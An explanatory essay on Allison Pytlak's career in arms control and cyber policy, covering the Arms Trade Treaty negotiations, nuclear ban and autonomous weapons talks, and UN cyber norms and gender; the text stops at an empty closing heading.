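# Allison Pytlak: a career in arms control and cyber policy

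## How did Pytlak enter arms control, and what did she do for the Arms Trade Treaty?

Allison Pytlak is a Senior Fellow at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, D.C., and directs its Cyber Program. Before working on cyber policy, she campaigned for treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and then for the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), the 2013 treaty that sets common rules for international transfers of conventional weapons.

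Non-governmental organisations and campaigns, known collectively as civil society, have no vote at the UN, so they must persuade the diplomats who do. They also monitor and report on talks between states, and sometimes help start a negotiation. The UN's disarmament office traces the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) to the 1990s, when civil society groups and Nobel Peace Prize laureates raised the alarm about an unregulated arms trade (UNODA, 2013). According to Control Arms, the international coalition that campaigned for the treaty, only Costa Rica, Mali and Cambodia publicly supported the idea in 2003.

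Such ideas usually surface in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. It meets each autumn in New York and sends the draft resolutions it approves to the full Assembly, which can adopt them by majority vote. Of the 59 texts the committee approved in 2012, 29 went to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, Concluding Session, Sends 59 Draft Texts to General Assembly* (2012). A treaty conference may instead require consensus, so that a decision passes only if no participating state objects, which can give one state a veto. The ATT failed twice under that rule before the Assembly adopted it by majority vote.

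### Landmines and cluster munitions

Pytlak earned her BA at the University of Toronto in 2004, according to University of Toronto Magazine. Her Stimson Center staff profile, *Allison Pytlak*, lists her subject as International Relations and includes an MA in the same field from the City University of New York, for which she researched cyber conflict between states. She studied for the MA part-time while she campaigned, and was only about halfway through after the Arms Trade Treaty's adoption in April 2013.

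Pytlak told the advocacy project Peace Is Sexy, in an interview titled *Allison Pytlak*, that she was unsure what to do after her first degree and began volunteering in Toronto for Mines Action Canada, the Canadian member of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). Through that group she attended a Youth Leadership Forum held alongside a diplomatic conference on the Mine Ban Treaty. A Ugandan woman there described losing a leg to a landmine on a rural bus journey, hours from the nearest medical help. Pytlak recalled being horrified to learn how common such stories were. She also met hundreds of people who worked against landmines, and came away convinced that civil society could change things. Shortly afterwards she became an intern with the ICBL in Geneva.

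In 2012 Pytlak wrote *The UN Arms Trade Treaty Must Survive* for PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. The author's note lists two more of her employers from these years, the International Peace Bureau, a federation of peace organisations, and Religions for Peace, a coalition of religious communities with its office opposite the UN in New York. The note gives no dates for the International Peace Bureau. Her work for Religions for Peace survives in print.

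Allison Pytlak is credited as the writer of *Cluster Munitions*, a 2008 guide for religious leaders from Religions for Peace. Its first section explains that a cluster munition is a large container that opens in the air and scatters dozens to hundreds of small bombs, sometimes over an area of two to four football fields. Many fail to explode and lie in fields and schoolyards like landmines. The guide then describes the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 governments had adopted in Dublin that May. States that join may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer the weapon. They have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and must ensure that survivors receive care.

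The guide's account of the convention is favorable but includes some criticism. Article 21 covers joint military operations between members and states outside the treaty. According to the guide, the article does not clearly forbid a member from deliberately assisting with the weapon's use or from hosting foreign stockpiles indefinitely. Four years later, Pytlak checked the draft ATT for similar gaps.

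The second section gives practical advice on advocacy, education and survivor care. It advises readers to write to ministers, place opinion articles of 500 to 800 words and attend international conferences, where diplomats "expect to be lobbied". Where people distrust outsiders, clergy can teach children not to pick up brightly coloured bomblets. For survivors, the section suggests ramps in places of worship, help finding work and long-term funds for repairing artificial limbs, and it treats this support as a matter of rights rather than charity. The last section contains two template letters, one urging a government to sign the convention and one on survivors' rights, along with an appeal by faith leaders from April 2008.

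Religions for Peace's 2010 companion guide, *Cluster Munitions in Lao PDR*, applies the material to Laos, where American bombing between 1964 and 1973 left as many as 86 million unexploded bomblets. By then Pytlak was the organisation's Disarmament Program Coordinator. Both guides include Religions for Peace's official position alongside her text, so they are better evidence of how she explained a treaty than of what she thought of it.

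### Control Arms and the failed talks of July 2012

By the autumn of 2012 Pytlak was campaign manager of Control Arms. Its secretariat, founded in 2011, coordinated the member organisations and represented them to governments at the UN.

The coalition had to work under a consensus rule that came from the United States. In October 2009 Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, promised American support for the negotiations as long as the conference made decisions by consensus. She argued that the rule was necessary to hold all countries to standards that would improve matters. The Arms Control Association (2009), a Washington research and advocacy group, noted that many saw the consensus provision in the draft resolution as a concession to American demands. That December the UN General Assembly called a four-week conference for 2012, to proceed "on the basis of consensus, to achieve a strong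 and robust treaty".

The conference opened in New York on 2 July 2012, and its president put forward a draft treaty on 26 July. On the last day, 27 July, the United States asked for more time, followed by Russia. The Control Arms statement in Oxfam's *Lack of Political Courage by Major Players Blamed for Delay in Negotiations* also names North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and JURIST's *Deadline for UN arms treaty passes without consensus* (2012) adds China. Asking for more time was enough to block the draft without voting it down. The Arms Control Association's *United States, Others Miss Chance on Global Arms Trade Treaty* (2012) describes the outstanding issues as few and none of them as central.

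Why the United States did so is less clear. The State Department spoke of "further review and refinement". But NRA-ILA (2012), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), reported that by 26 July 51 senators had signed a letter against any treaty that infringed American rights. A presidential election was also just over three months away. Pytlak wrote in her article that officials denied that the election or the gun lobby was the reason, but she did not say whether she believed them.

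### What Pytlak wanted changed

Her PassBlue article appeared on 2 November 2012, five days before the First Committee voted on whether to hold a second conference. She described the July draft as "a solid document that is not quite bulletproof" and listed the places where Control Arms wanted better wording.

The first issue was ammunition. A treaty that controls rifles but not cartridges does little about the rifles already in a war zone. The campaign got part of what it wanted. The United Nations press release on the final text, *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’ to Arms Trade*, explains that ammunition has its own article, Article 3, outside the list of weapons that defines the treaty's scope. States must run a national system to control ammunition exports, and the absolute prohibitions in Article 6 also apply to ammunition. In *UN puts human rights at heart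 of historic Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), Amnesty International conceded that some of the other provisions leave ammunition out.

Pytlak called one clause a loophole because it allowed states to transfer weapons if they labelled the transfer as part of a defence cooperation agreement. Amnesty International USA also reported that month that governments were working on the problem. But some importing states wanted to protect these agreements. India's delegate said in March 2013 that her country would take measures to keep the treaty from disturbing them. The campaign did not entirely get its way on this point, since Article 26 of the final treaty still bars parties from citing the treaty as grounds for voiding defence cooperation agreements with one another.

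Pytlak devoted one sentence to the draft's language on genocide and its weak reporting duties. Article 6 of the final text forbids states to transfer arms they know would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Vuk Jeremić, the president of the General Assembly, said exporters would be legally required to report their sales and transfers. Pakistan voted for the treaty but complained that it had no clear mechanism for holding exporters to account if they ignored their obligations.

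Her remaining worry was procedure. The resolution before the First Committee kept the consensus rule for the second conference, and delegates had already argued in February 2012 over what consensus meant. She wrote that some states were acting as though any one country could shut down the whole process at the final stage. She feared a "diplomatic Ground Hog Day", in which the talks would fail again and need another restart.

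### The veto, and the way around it

The Final United Nations Conference on the Arms Trade Treaty ran from 18 to 28 March 2013. On the last afternoon, its president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, announced that the meeting was ready to adopt the text. Iran raised a point of order and objected, followed by North Korea and Syria.

The United Nations' *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty* describes the hours of debate that followed. Mexico suggested adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN had no real definition of consensus. Syria's delegate read out a legal opinion that consensus meant the absence of a formal objection, and pointed out that Syria had just made one. Russia sided with Syria and called Mexico's idea an "unacceptable manipulation". The conference closed without a treaty. In a Control Arms press release, Anna Macdonald, who led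 Oxfam's arms control work, complained that three states had taken the world "hostage".

So Pytlak had read the rule correctly. Three states objected, but the first objection would have sufficed.

The restart she dreaded did not happen, because the UN General Assembly had kept the item open and could vote on it. In paragraph 7 of its resolution *The arms trade treaty* (2013), the Assembly decided "to remain seized of the matter" and asked the conference president to report back as soon as possible after 28 March. The First Committee had approved the text on 7 November 2012 by 157 votes to none, with 18 abstentions; Iran alone voted against two of its paragraphs. Control Arms attributes the provision to intense lobbying by civil society but credits no individual, and Pytlak's article does not mention the provision.

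On the night of the failure, Kenya used the opening to propose, on behalf of 12 states, sending the treaty to the General Assembly. The 12 included the United States, which had demanded the consensus rule.

On 2 April 2013 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. UNODA adds that Angola and Cape Verde later said they had meant to vote in favour, which would have made 156. Iran, North Korea and Syria voted against:

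- Iran objected mainly that the treaty did not ban transfers to foreign occupiers.
- North Korea rejected the idea that exporters should judge the human rights record of importers.
- Syria complained that the text did not prohibit arming non-state groups.

Other governments shared the last complaint. Nicaragua called the omission dangerous and recalled that outsiders had supplied armed groups on its territory in the 1980s. Cuba, Ecuador and Indonesia abstained and said that the treaty favoured exporters over importers. Several speakers thought that more time and flexibility could have produced a text everyone could accept. This is the best argument for the consensus rule, and the campaign never fully answered it, because a majority that adopts a treaty cannot make the minority join. But the three states that blocked the text in March gave little sign that another round would have satisfied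 them.

Pytlak told Peace Is Sexy that hearing the words "The Treaty is adopted" was extremely emotional and that she considered that day her biggest accomplishment. She added that many others had worked on the ATT for longer than she had.

### Gun rights and arms sales

The loudest opposition came from the American gun lobby. Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's executive vice-president, told the July 2012 conference that no treaty covering civilian firearms was acceptable. NRA-ILA's *NRA Fights for Second Amendment as U.N. Moves Forward on Arms Trade* (2012) argued that the draft covered civilian arms and ammunition, and that to control them a government would have to register guns, license owners and keep large new records. The NRA conceded that a treaty could not override the US Constitution, but argued that it could override earlier statutes and that a hostile administration might apply parts of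 it even without ratification.

Pytlak's article dismisses the claim, including the talk of "a UN gun grab", as inaccurate without arguing the point. The Arms Control Association (2012) replied that the treaty applies only to international transfers. Thomas Countryman, the lead American negotiator, told Horner and Kimball in *Advancing the Arms Trade Treaty* that it would not affect constitutional rights inside the United States. He said it requires lists of weapon types, not of gun owners. The NRA was right that the treaty covers small arms, but its conclusion does not follow, because nothing in the treaty regulates domestic gun ownership.

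The peace movement raised a harder objection. A reader commenting on Pytlak's article complained that PassBlue had illustrated it with a photograph from the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British group that did not support the treaty, and the editors replaced the picture. CAAT's parliamentary co-ordinator, Ann Feltham, explained the group's reasons in a March 2013 article, *Why an arms trade treaty won't stop the arms trade*. She wrote that many of the sceptics had helped to win the landmine ban, but that landmines had been of marginal interest to the big arms companies. Fighter jets and tanks were central to their profits, she argued, and governments would not back a treaty that stopped those sales. She quoted a British minister, Alistair Burt, who expected the treaty to make British industry "more competitive".

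CAAT also feared that a treaty would make the arms trade respectable. Once the text was final, the group pointed to the treaty's recognition of states' legitimate commercial interests in the trade. CAAT's *The arms trade treaty is weak and legitimises arms sales* predicted that the treaty would be "ineffective at best and counterproductive at worst". CAAT's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2021) repeats the charge and adds that Britain kept approving exports that its own rules should have stopped.

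Countryman's interview supports CAAT's position to a surprising degree. He called the ATT a trade regulation treaty rather than an arms control treaty, and said that it required no change to American export rules, which pleased the defence companies. He defended it on the grounds that it would bring other countries up to a minimum standard. Supporters could also reply that Article 7 gives critics a standard to hold governments to, because it requires them to assess, before authorising an export, whether the arms could be used in serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

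In her article, Pytlak promised common rules for the trade and the strongest possible norm, but not a smaller trade, so CAAT's objection only partly applies. CAAT's forecast about the volume of sales has held up well, since Control Arms itself described 2025 as a year of increasing arms sales.

### The treaty after ten years

The treaty entered into force on 24 December 2014. For its tenth anniversary, the Stimson Center, by then Pytlak's employer, collected sober assessments from people who had worked on it. Elizabeth Kirkham of Saferworld, a British peacebuilding organisation, wrote that the treaty appeared to have had "minimal impact" on the humanitarian crises of the decade. Many arms producers remain outside it. Too many members apply it weakly, with no mechanism to hold them to account, and a few states that have signed but not ratified it arguably act against its purpose. Still, she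 thought it quite possible that there would have been more conflict without the treaty.

Macdonald, who went on to direct Control Arms, contributed to the same Stimson Center series. She described official meetings dominated by unpaid contributions and declining reporting. At one, the chair told a Palestinian delegate who raised arms transfers to "stick to the agenda topics", although the topic was how well Articles 6 and 7 were working. She saw the treaty's real effect in the courts, where campaigners from Canada to the Netherlands had used it to challenge export decisions. She credited a Dutch case with stopping exports of parts for F-35 fighter jets. As a former leader of the campaign, she had reason to look for successes, but she also acknowledged that they are hard to see from outside. She first asked governments to disclose the sales they refuse.

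## What did she work on at Reaching Critical Will?

After Control Arms, Pytlak moved to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation founded in 1915, and worked in its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will. The programme monitors UN disarmament meetings and lobbies at them. Felicity Ruby started it in 1999, and in its first years it dealt mainly with nuclear weapons. Its director, Ray Acheson, told Michal Onderco in an interview that it now also covers the arms trade, small arms, explosive weapons and autonomous weapons.

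Much of the programme's work is taking notes. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, its staff write a daily report, deliver statements and lobby alongside other campaigners, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems*. Delegates get the reports while the talks are still under way. The programme also keeps an archive of statements and documents. WILPF's *Advancing Peace through Feminist Activism for Disarmament and Demilitarisation* dates the programme's coverage of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to 2000 and of the First Committee to 2002. During the committee's autumn session, the programme publishes a weekly newsletter, the First Committee Monitor. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor 2018* (2018) describes the newsletter as a joint effort by non-governmental organisations to make the committee's work easier to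 follow.

The coverage reflects the views of WILPF, which rejects militarism "in all its forms" and blames it for diverting society's resources to weapons and war. A typical issue combines a fairly dry record of who said what with an editorial arguing for disarmament, and Pytlak wrote both.

It is unclear when she joined. An undated biography from the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, lists her as a programme consultant after her time at Control Arms. This was presumably the earlier of her two posts. She was there by 2017, when University of Toronto Magazine profiled her and Acheson, a fellow Toronto graduate she had met in New York in 2008. The two were then the programme's only staff and shared most projects, so it is hard to tell their work apart unless one of them signed it. By April 2018 she was programme manager and Acheson was director. Emma Bjertén is now the programme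 manager.

### The nuclear ban treaty

In 2017 the UN hosted talks on a treaty to outlaw nuclear weapons, after earlier UN treaties had tried to limit their spread and testing. At least 113 countries took part, but none of the nuclear-armed ones did. Acheson and Pytlak wrote recommendations for a strong treaty, and in June they helped to organise a women's march in New York to support the ban. University of Toronto Magazine does not describe the recommendations, so their effect on the final text is hard to judge.

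States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, and it entered into force in 2021. It binds only the states that join. Acheson argued that a ban puts nuclear weapons in the same legal category as chemical and biological weapons, and so makes nuclear arsenals politically untenable over time.

According to InterviewHer, a directory of experts for journalists, Pytlak served on "the governance body" of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that received the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. Her exact role is uncertain because Acheson represented WILPF on ICAN's steering committee from 2008 to 2024, according to Acheson's staff biography at Reaching Critical Will. Pytlak may have shared that seat or held another one.

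The nuclear-armed states objected to a ban, saying that their weapons deter war and that disarmament has to proceed step by step as trust between states improves. In 2018 the United States presented a version of the second argument under the name "Creating the Conditions for Nuclear Disarmament".

Pytlak discussed the dispute over the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in two signed editorials for the First Committee Monitor. *United action?* (2017) describes the committee's first session after the treaty's adoption. Nuclear-armed states were refusing to acknowledge any reference to the treaty in any resolution, and the exchanges between delegations had become "increasingly vitriolic". She called the step-by-step approach to disarmament nonsensical. She didn't attribute all of the hostility to the treaty. Russia had just vetoed a Security Council resolution to extend an investigation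 into chemical weapons in Syria, and she expected that dispute to carry over into the committee's votes.

A year later, she gave a fuller reply in *Humanitarian disarmament is here to stay* (2018). She wrote that the nuclear-armed states cite a lack of trust as their reason for keeping and expanding their arsenals, but that the arsenals themselves cause insecurity. She quoted Sweden's delegate as saying that a tense security climate made disarmament more urgent, and South Africa's as saying that maintaining nuclear arsenals costs more than double the development aid given to Africa. Her later commentary for the European Leadership Network, *The nuclear-armed states are creating the conditions for NPT collapse*, reversed the American slogan and blamed the crisis in the treaty on those states' failure to disarm.

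She makes a good point about circularity. If distrust justifies the weapons and the weapons produce distrust, the right conditions may never arrive. But this doesn't settle whether the weapons have prevented wars between the states that own them, and on deterrence she cites only South Africa's denial in her editorial. She also wrote that the states resisting the new approach were "rapidly becoming a minority". Being in the minority matters a great deal in a vote, as the Arms Trade Treaty showed, but it matters less when the minority owns all the weapons in question.

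The 2018 editorial also gives the clearest account of the idea behind her campaigning, humanitarian disarmament. She took her definition from a joint civil society statement, which puts protecting civilians ahead of traditional ideas of national security and takes into account environmental harm and the different effects of weapons on women and men. As evidence that the approach works, she cited the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and the arms trade. She also admitted that the joint statement, delivered just before lunch as delegates were leaving the room, had made little impression.

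Her choice of what to report reflected the programme's feminist side. In 2017 she highlighted a statement that Canada made on behalf of 42 other countries about women's participation in disarmament bodies. She wrote that the subject had never received so much attention in that part of the committee's debate, but that governments still had to act on their words. She quoted Ireland's delegate, who told colleagues to look around the room if they doubted the gender imbalance.

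### The talks on killer robots

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers. The first meetings were informal. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to any interested state and to registered non-governmental organisations. It makes decisions by consensus.

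WILPF is a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that non-governmental organisations launched in April 2013 to win a ban on the weapons before they came into use. WILPF's guide to killer robots (2021) defines them as weapons that operate without "meaningful human control" over the selection and engagement of targets.

WILPF's basic argument is the moral one that taking a life requires a person who can answer for it, which a machine cannot do. Mary Wareham (2017), writing as the campaign's coordinator, made the legal argument in *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires an attacker to tell civilians from fighters and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Wareham doubted that a machine could ever fully make such judgements, and thought that probably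 nobody could be held responsible for the unlawful ones. She also warned that weapons acting faster than people can follow might cause a conflict to escalate out of control.

Acheson (2021), in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence*, added the feminist argument. A weapon that targets people has to sort them by data, and software already misidentifies people and reproduces biases about race and gender. Acheson expected rich countries to use the weapons mostly against poorer ones, and to use force more readily because they had them. Acheson wanted an outright ban, starting with weapons that target people. The law on mines offers a precedent, since it treats mines set off by people differently from other mines, even when both work in the same way.

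The opposing governments replied that existing law is enough. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law at the April 2018 session, and about two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for it at that time. The rules on civilians and proportionality already apply to every weapon, and the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol requires states to review new weapons. American delegates warned against judging machines in the abstract instead of by their effects. Some governments also argue that greater autonomy could make attacks more precise and so spare civilians.

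On precision, Acheson answered that governments that cared about civilians would stop using explosive weapons in towns. That questions their motives but leaves open whether a more precise weapon would kill fewer people. Wareham replied more convincingly that states have often added specific treaties to the general law when a weapon posed a particular danger to civilians. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) argues that the disagreement is itself the problem, because governments that can't agree on whether the law is adequate will apply it differently. This seems right, but it supports clearer rules more than a total ban.

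### One week in April 2018

Almost all the records of Pytlak's part in these talks come from the session of 9 to 13 April 2018. Wareham lists her as one of three WILPF delegates in a campaign delegation of more than two dozen, and thanks her for sharing her notes. On the first day, she spoke at a campaign side event about a related subject. Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018) reports her remark that "cyber-attack" had more than 15 working definitions and that people in the field were talking past one another.

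She found the same thing in the main room. The previous November, a Chinese delegate had said that some speakers were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys, and the programme's newsletter, the CCW Report, had combined the three animals into a "unizonk". Pytlak's *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (2018) repeats the joke, then summarises two days of debate, covering the positions of 25 governments.

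The summary shows why the definition mattered. China wanted to count only weapons that are lethal, totally autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves, which hardly any military would want. France said that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist, and Russia said that even highly autonomous systems are always under human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) looked instead at whether a machine performs the critical functions of choosing and attacking a target, which some existing weapons do. At the end of the week China announced its support for a ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them, and under its narrow definition such a ban would require militaries to give up very little.

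Pytlak preferred to keep the question simple. She wrote that campaigners wanted to concentrate on meaningful human control over identifying, selecting and engaging targets, because long technical arguments could become an excuse for delay. She also wanted to stop using the word "lethal" to limit the talks. Switzerland, Ireland, Austria, Sweden and Canada had also begun to doubt the word.

Pytlak stated her position most plainly in her closing editorial, *Choices* (2018). She argued that a prohibition was the best response to autonomous weapons and that the alternatives had merit but "do not go far enough". She conceded that a prohibition would be hard to negotiate and pointed to the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. In cyberspace, she wrote, states had agreed on some norms, but the gap between the law and the technology kept growing and might never close. She feared the same would happen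 with autonomous weapons if governments did not act quickly.

The editorial's claim that "the genie is not yet out of the bottle" has aged badly, though her warning that the law would fall behind has held up much better. The first claim was debatable even when she wrote it, since the Dutch peace organisation PAX had already published a list of weapons able to select and attack targets. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* now describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality".

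Pytlak wrote much less about autonomous weapons than Acheson did. Reaching Critical Will published eleven editions of the CCW Report in 2018, and Pytlak signed the lead article in at least two. Acheson edited the newsletter in November 2017 and signed editorials including *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* (2016), *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017) and *A simple premise* (2018). Pytlak reported and advocated at these talks and made her own case for a ban, but WILPF's position on killer robots was mainly Acheson's work.

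The expert group finished its latest three-year mandate in September 2026 with a report that affirms the need for human control and judgement, after Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. The decision on whether to open negotiations passed to the November 2026 Review Conference, which decides by consensus, so majority support is not enough.

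### Arms sales and gender-based violence

Pytlak continued to work on the arms trade after she left Control Arms. The Arms Trade Treaty requires exporters to consider the risk that their weapons will be used for serious acts of gender-based violence. Acheson led WILPF's campaign for that language during the negotiations, according to the health charity Medact, and Pytlak later promoted the provision. In the autumn of 2018 she spoke at one event on the treaty's role in preventing gender-based violence and at another on how conventional arms control can prevent conflict, as Reaching Critical Will's *November 2018 E-News* (2018) reports.

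Her work on Canadian arms sales is less well documented. Under her media experience, InterviewHer lists an article accusing Justin Trudeau's government of fuelling the humanitarian crisis in Yemen, an Amnesty International Canada page calling for an end to arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and a piece on Donald Trump's plans to increase American arms sales. The list doesn't show whether she wrote, co-signed or was interviewed for each one. She appears to have taken part publicly in the argument over these sales, but the list isn't enough to attribute any particular sentence to her.

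She also co-hosted *Think & Resist*, a WILPF podcast whose subjects include military spending and autonomous weapons.

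## How did she come to specialise in cyber security?

Pytlak first worked on cyber security in her master's research on cyber conflict between states. She also wrote a book chapter on the subject with George Mitchell. They took pairs of rival states and examined which conditions accompanied the publicly known cyberattacks that these states sponsored between 2000 and 2014. Their data could not include attacks that were undetected or undisclosed. They found that existing research offered contradictory hypotheses about why states carry out such attacks. They also warned that past attacks might not be a reliable guide to future ones, because a sudden invention could shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

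At WILPF, Reaching Critical Will already covered the First Committee, whose work included cyber security. Russia had introduced a resolution on "information security" in the committee in 1998.

### The UN talks and the cyber norms

Pytlak tells the history in *Cyberspace and the malicious use of information and communications technology*, a chapter on the events of 2021 for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. From 2004 the UN convened six Groups of Governmental Experts, each with 15 to 25 states. The groups met in private and reported to the General Assembly. The 2013 report established that international law applies in cyberspace. The 2015 report added 11 cyber norms, which are voluntary, non-binding standards for how states should behave there.

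Under one norm, states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber operations that break international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Another protects computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with attacks as they happen. Under a third, a government that is the victim of an incident should consider all relevant information, including the wider context. The General Assembly endorsed the norms, but there is no set penalty for ignoring them.

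The talks split in 2018, when the First Committee approved both a Russian proposal for an open-ended working group (OEWG) that any UN member could join and a US proposal for another closed expert group. In *Solving the Rubik's cube* (2018), a post for the Forum on the Arms Trade, Pytlak complained that "two of the world's largest cyber bullies" were now leading the work. She was also wary of the cyber treaty that Russia had long wanted, because parts of its draft could have legitimised government restrictions on the internet at home. Her main complaint was that almost no information about harm to people reached the negotiators, who talked about cyberspace mostly in military terms.

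### Reporting on the talks, and getting others into the room

The first OEWG met from 2019 to March 2021 and worked by consensus. Pytlak covered it in the Cyber Peace & Security Monitor, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks. Her editorial on the last session, *A win for diplomacy* (2021), explains how the delegates agreed on a text. By the Wednesday of the final week, the draft was unacceptable to several governments. Russia suggested moving the long section that recorded disagreements into an attached chair's summary, which nobody would have to approve. The group adopted the shorter report on Friday 12 March.

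The reference to international humanitarian law was among the things given up to reach consensus. China, Cuba and Venezuela opposed it, and states on their side argued that applying that law to cyberspace would militarise it. Supporters of a treaty got a mention of "possible legally binding obligations", and Western governments got the existing norms reaffirmed. Iran disassociated itself from the parts it disliked but did not use the consensus rule to block the report, as it had done with the Arms Trade Treaty eight years earlier.

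The consensus rule can weaken a text even when nobody uses the veto. Pytlak quoted Liechtenstein's complaint that the format favoured "containment over progress and minority restraint over majority aspiration". She still considered the report a win for diplomacy, partly because every UN member could take part for the first time. But she doubted it would change much. States were using proxies and attacking critical infrastructure, although they had endorsed UN reports that ruled out both, and the group had adopted none of the accountability mechanisms that governments and civil society had proposed.

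Civil society groups had a harder time getting in. Organisations accredited to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) could attend the formal meetings. Others normally need to apply on a no-objection basis, so one government can keep an organisation out without a vote. Pytlak wrote that excluding groups without ECOSOC status had kept out people with relevant expertise. She welcomed the consultations that friendly governments helped to organise outside the formal sessions, but insisted that they "cannot become standard practice". She argued that civil society groups should be present when states write the rules, because they help to carry out what states agree and represent the people affected.

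The argument is stronger for some groups than for others. An organisation that trains governments to handle cyber incidents can tell negotiators whether a proposal would work, but a group's claim to speak for affected communities is harder to check. Giving any one government a veto is a poor way to decide which groups have the stronger case.

She also argued for access elsewhere. Her publications page at the Forum on the Arms Trade lists a Chatham House podcast from November 2020 on engaging civil society in cyberspace, and her Stimson Center profile describes her as a liaison and advocate for civil society in the OEWG. Access remained a problem with the second OEWG, which began its substantive work in December 2021 with a mandate until 2025. ICT4Peace's *Cyber Security at UN GA’s First Committee 2021* points out that the resolution endorsing the group in autumn 2021 did not mention any role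 for civil society or companies.

In November 2021 Pytlak discussed her work on episode 4 of *Community Conversations*, a podcast from the security company Kaspersky. The episode was about why cyber security needs more gender equity, and she had already published her main argument on that question.

### Why gender matters in a cyberattack

Pytlak wrote *Why Gender Matters in International Cyber Security* with Deborah Brown. WILPF and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a digital rights network, published it in April 2020 and submitted it to the OEWG. Canada's foreign ministry had commissioned the research.

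Brown and Pytlak (2020) start with unequal access to the internet. In 2019, 48 percent of women worldwide used it, compared with 58 percent of men. Women who do get online may depend on it more, for income or education they can't get elsewhere. A cyber attack can therefore hurt women differently even if the attacker never thought about them.

They apply this to internet shutdowns, data breaches and disinformation. In Pakistan's tribal areas, where a shutdown began in 2016, interviewees said some women had studied online because they had little access to schools. When they lost their connection, they had to drop out, while men could still attend classes. In Cameroon and Ethiopia, women who sold household goods through messaging groups lost their customers.

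In the starkest example, the city of São Paulo exposed the data of an estimated 650,000 patients in 2016, including records of 4,237 abortions. Brazil prohibits most abortions, so a leaked record could lead to prosecution. The disinformation examples include fake sex videos of female politicians in Georgia before the 2016 elections, and Russian accounts that posed as black American feminists as early as 2014.

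Brown and Pytlak acknowledge that some of this evidence is thin. They had two months. For the part on shutdowns, they interviewed people from or working on seven countries, and they say the cases are not representative. All of these interviewees were women, except for one queer person in Iran. They left out girls and could not study the full range of gender identities. The lack of interviews with men is an important limitation, because showing that effects differ by gender requires a comparison, and here the comparison often depends on the interviewees' judgement of how men fared.

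The evidence also doesn't fully match the title. Governments imposed most of the shutdowns on their own populations, and none of the data breaches took place in an international conflict. Brown and Pytlak extrapolate from these cases to attacks between states. This is reasonable for the type of harm, since a woman who loses her only route to education is harmed whoever caused the shutdown. But the evidence doesn't show how often states do this to each other, or how many people they harm.

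The figures on participation in the talks are more reliable. On average, women made up 20.2 percent of the UN's cyber expert groups, although the sixth group had equal numbers of women and men after the Secretary-General committed to parity. At the OEWG's first session in September 2019, women were 32 percent of participants and led 24 percent of delegations. By February 2020 their share of participants had risen to 39 percent (148 women and 233 men), but 34 of the 114 delegations still had no women, while 10 had no men.

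Brown and Pytlak attribute much of the rise to a fellowship, funded by five governments, that brought about 25 female officials to the session. By a rough calculation, the share would have been about 35 percent without these women, so the fellowship accounts for more than half of the increase. Much of the gain could disappear if the funding stopped.

On whether more women would change the outcome, the paper relies on research about peace talks, including a study of 82 agreements in which those with female signatories tended to last longer. That finding is a correlation from a different kind of negotiation. The paper also makes a simpler argument that doesn't need such evidence, which is that cyber security affects women, so they should have an equal chance to take part in decisions about it. It does not treat increasing the number of women as enough. One of the five female officials interviewed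 for this part had sometimes asked a male colleague to repeat her points because she felt that nobody was listening.

Several of the recommendations are practical. Companies and governments should collect less personal data, so there is less to leak, and people who respond to cyber incidents should learn to recognise gendered harm. Governments should audit their cyber policies for gaps and keep records of who attends meetings. Another recommendation is for the OEWG to acknowledge that cyber operations can affect people differently by gender.

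The effect on the talks is hard to isolate. *Advancing Gender Considerations in the Cyber OEWG*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that a May 2020 draft of the group's report recognised the importance of women's participation and leadership. The draft came only weeks after Brown and Pytlak's submission, and several delegations had been raising gender themselves. APC later drew on Brown and Pytlak's work for a policy framework, and Pytlak returned to the subject with UNIDIR in *Mainstreaming Gender in Cybersecurity* (2026).

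### What small arms could teach cyber diplomats

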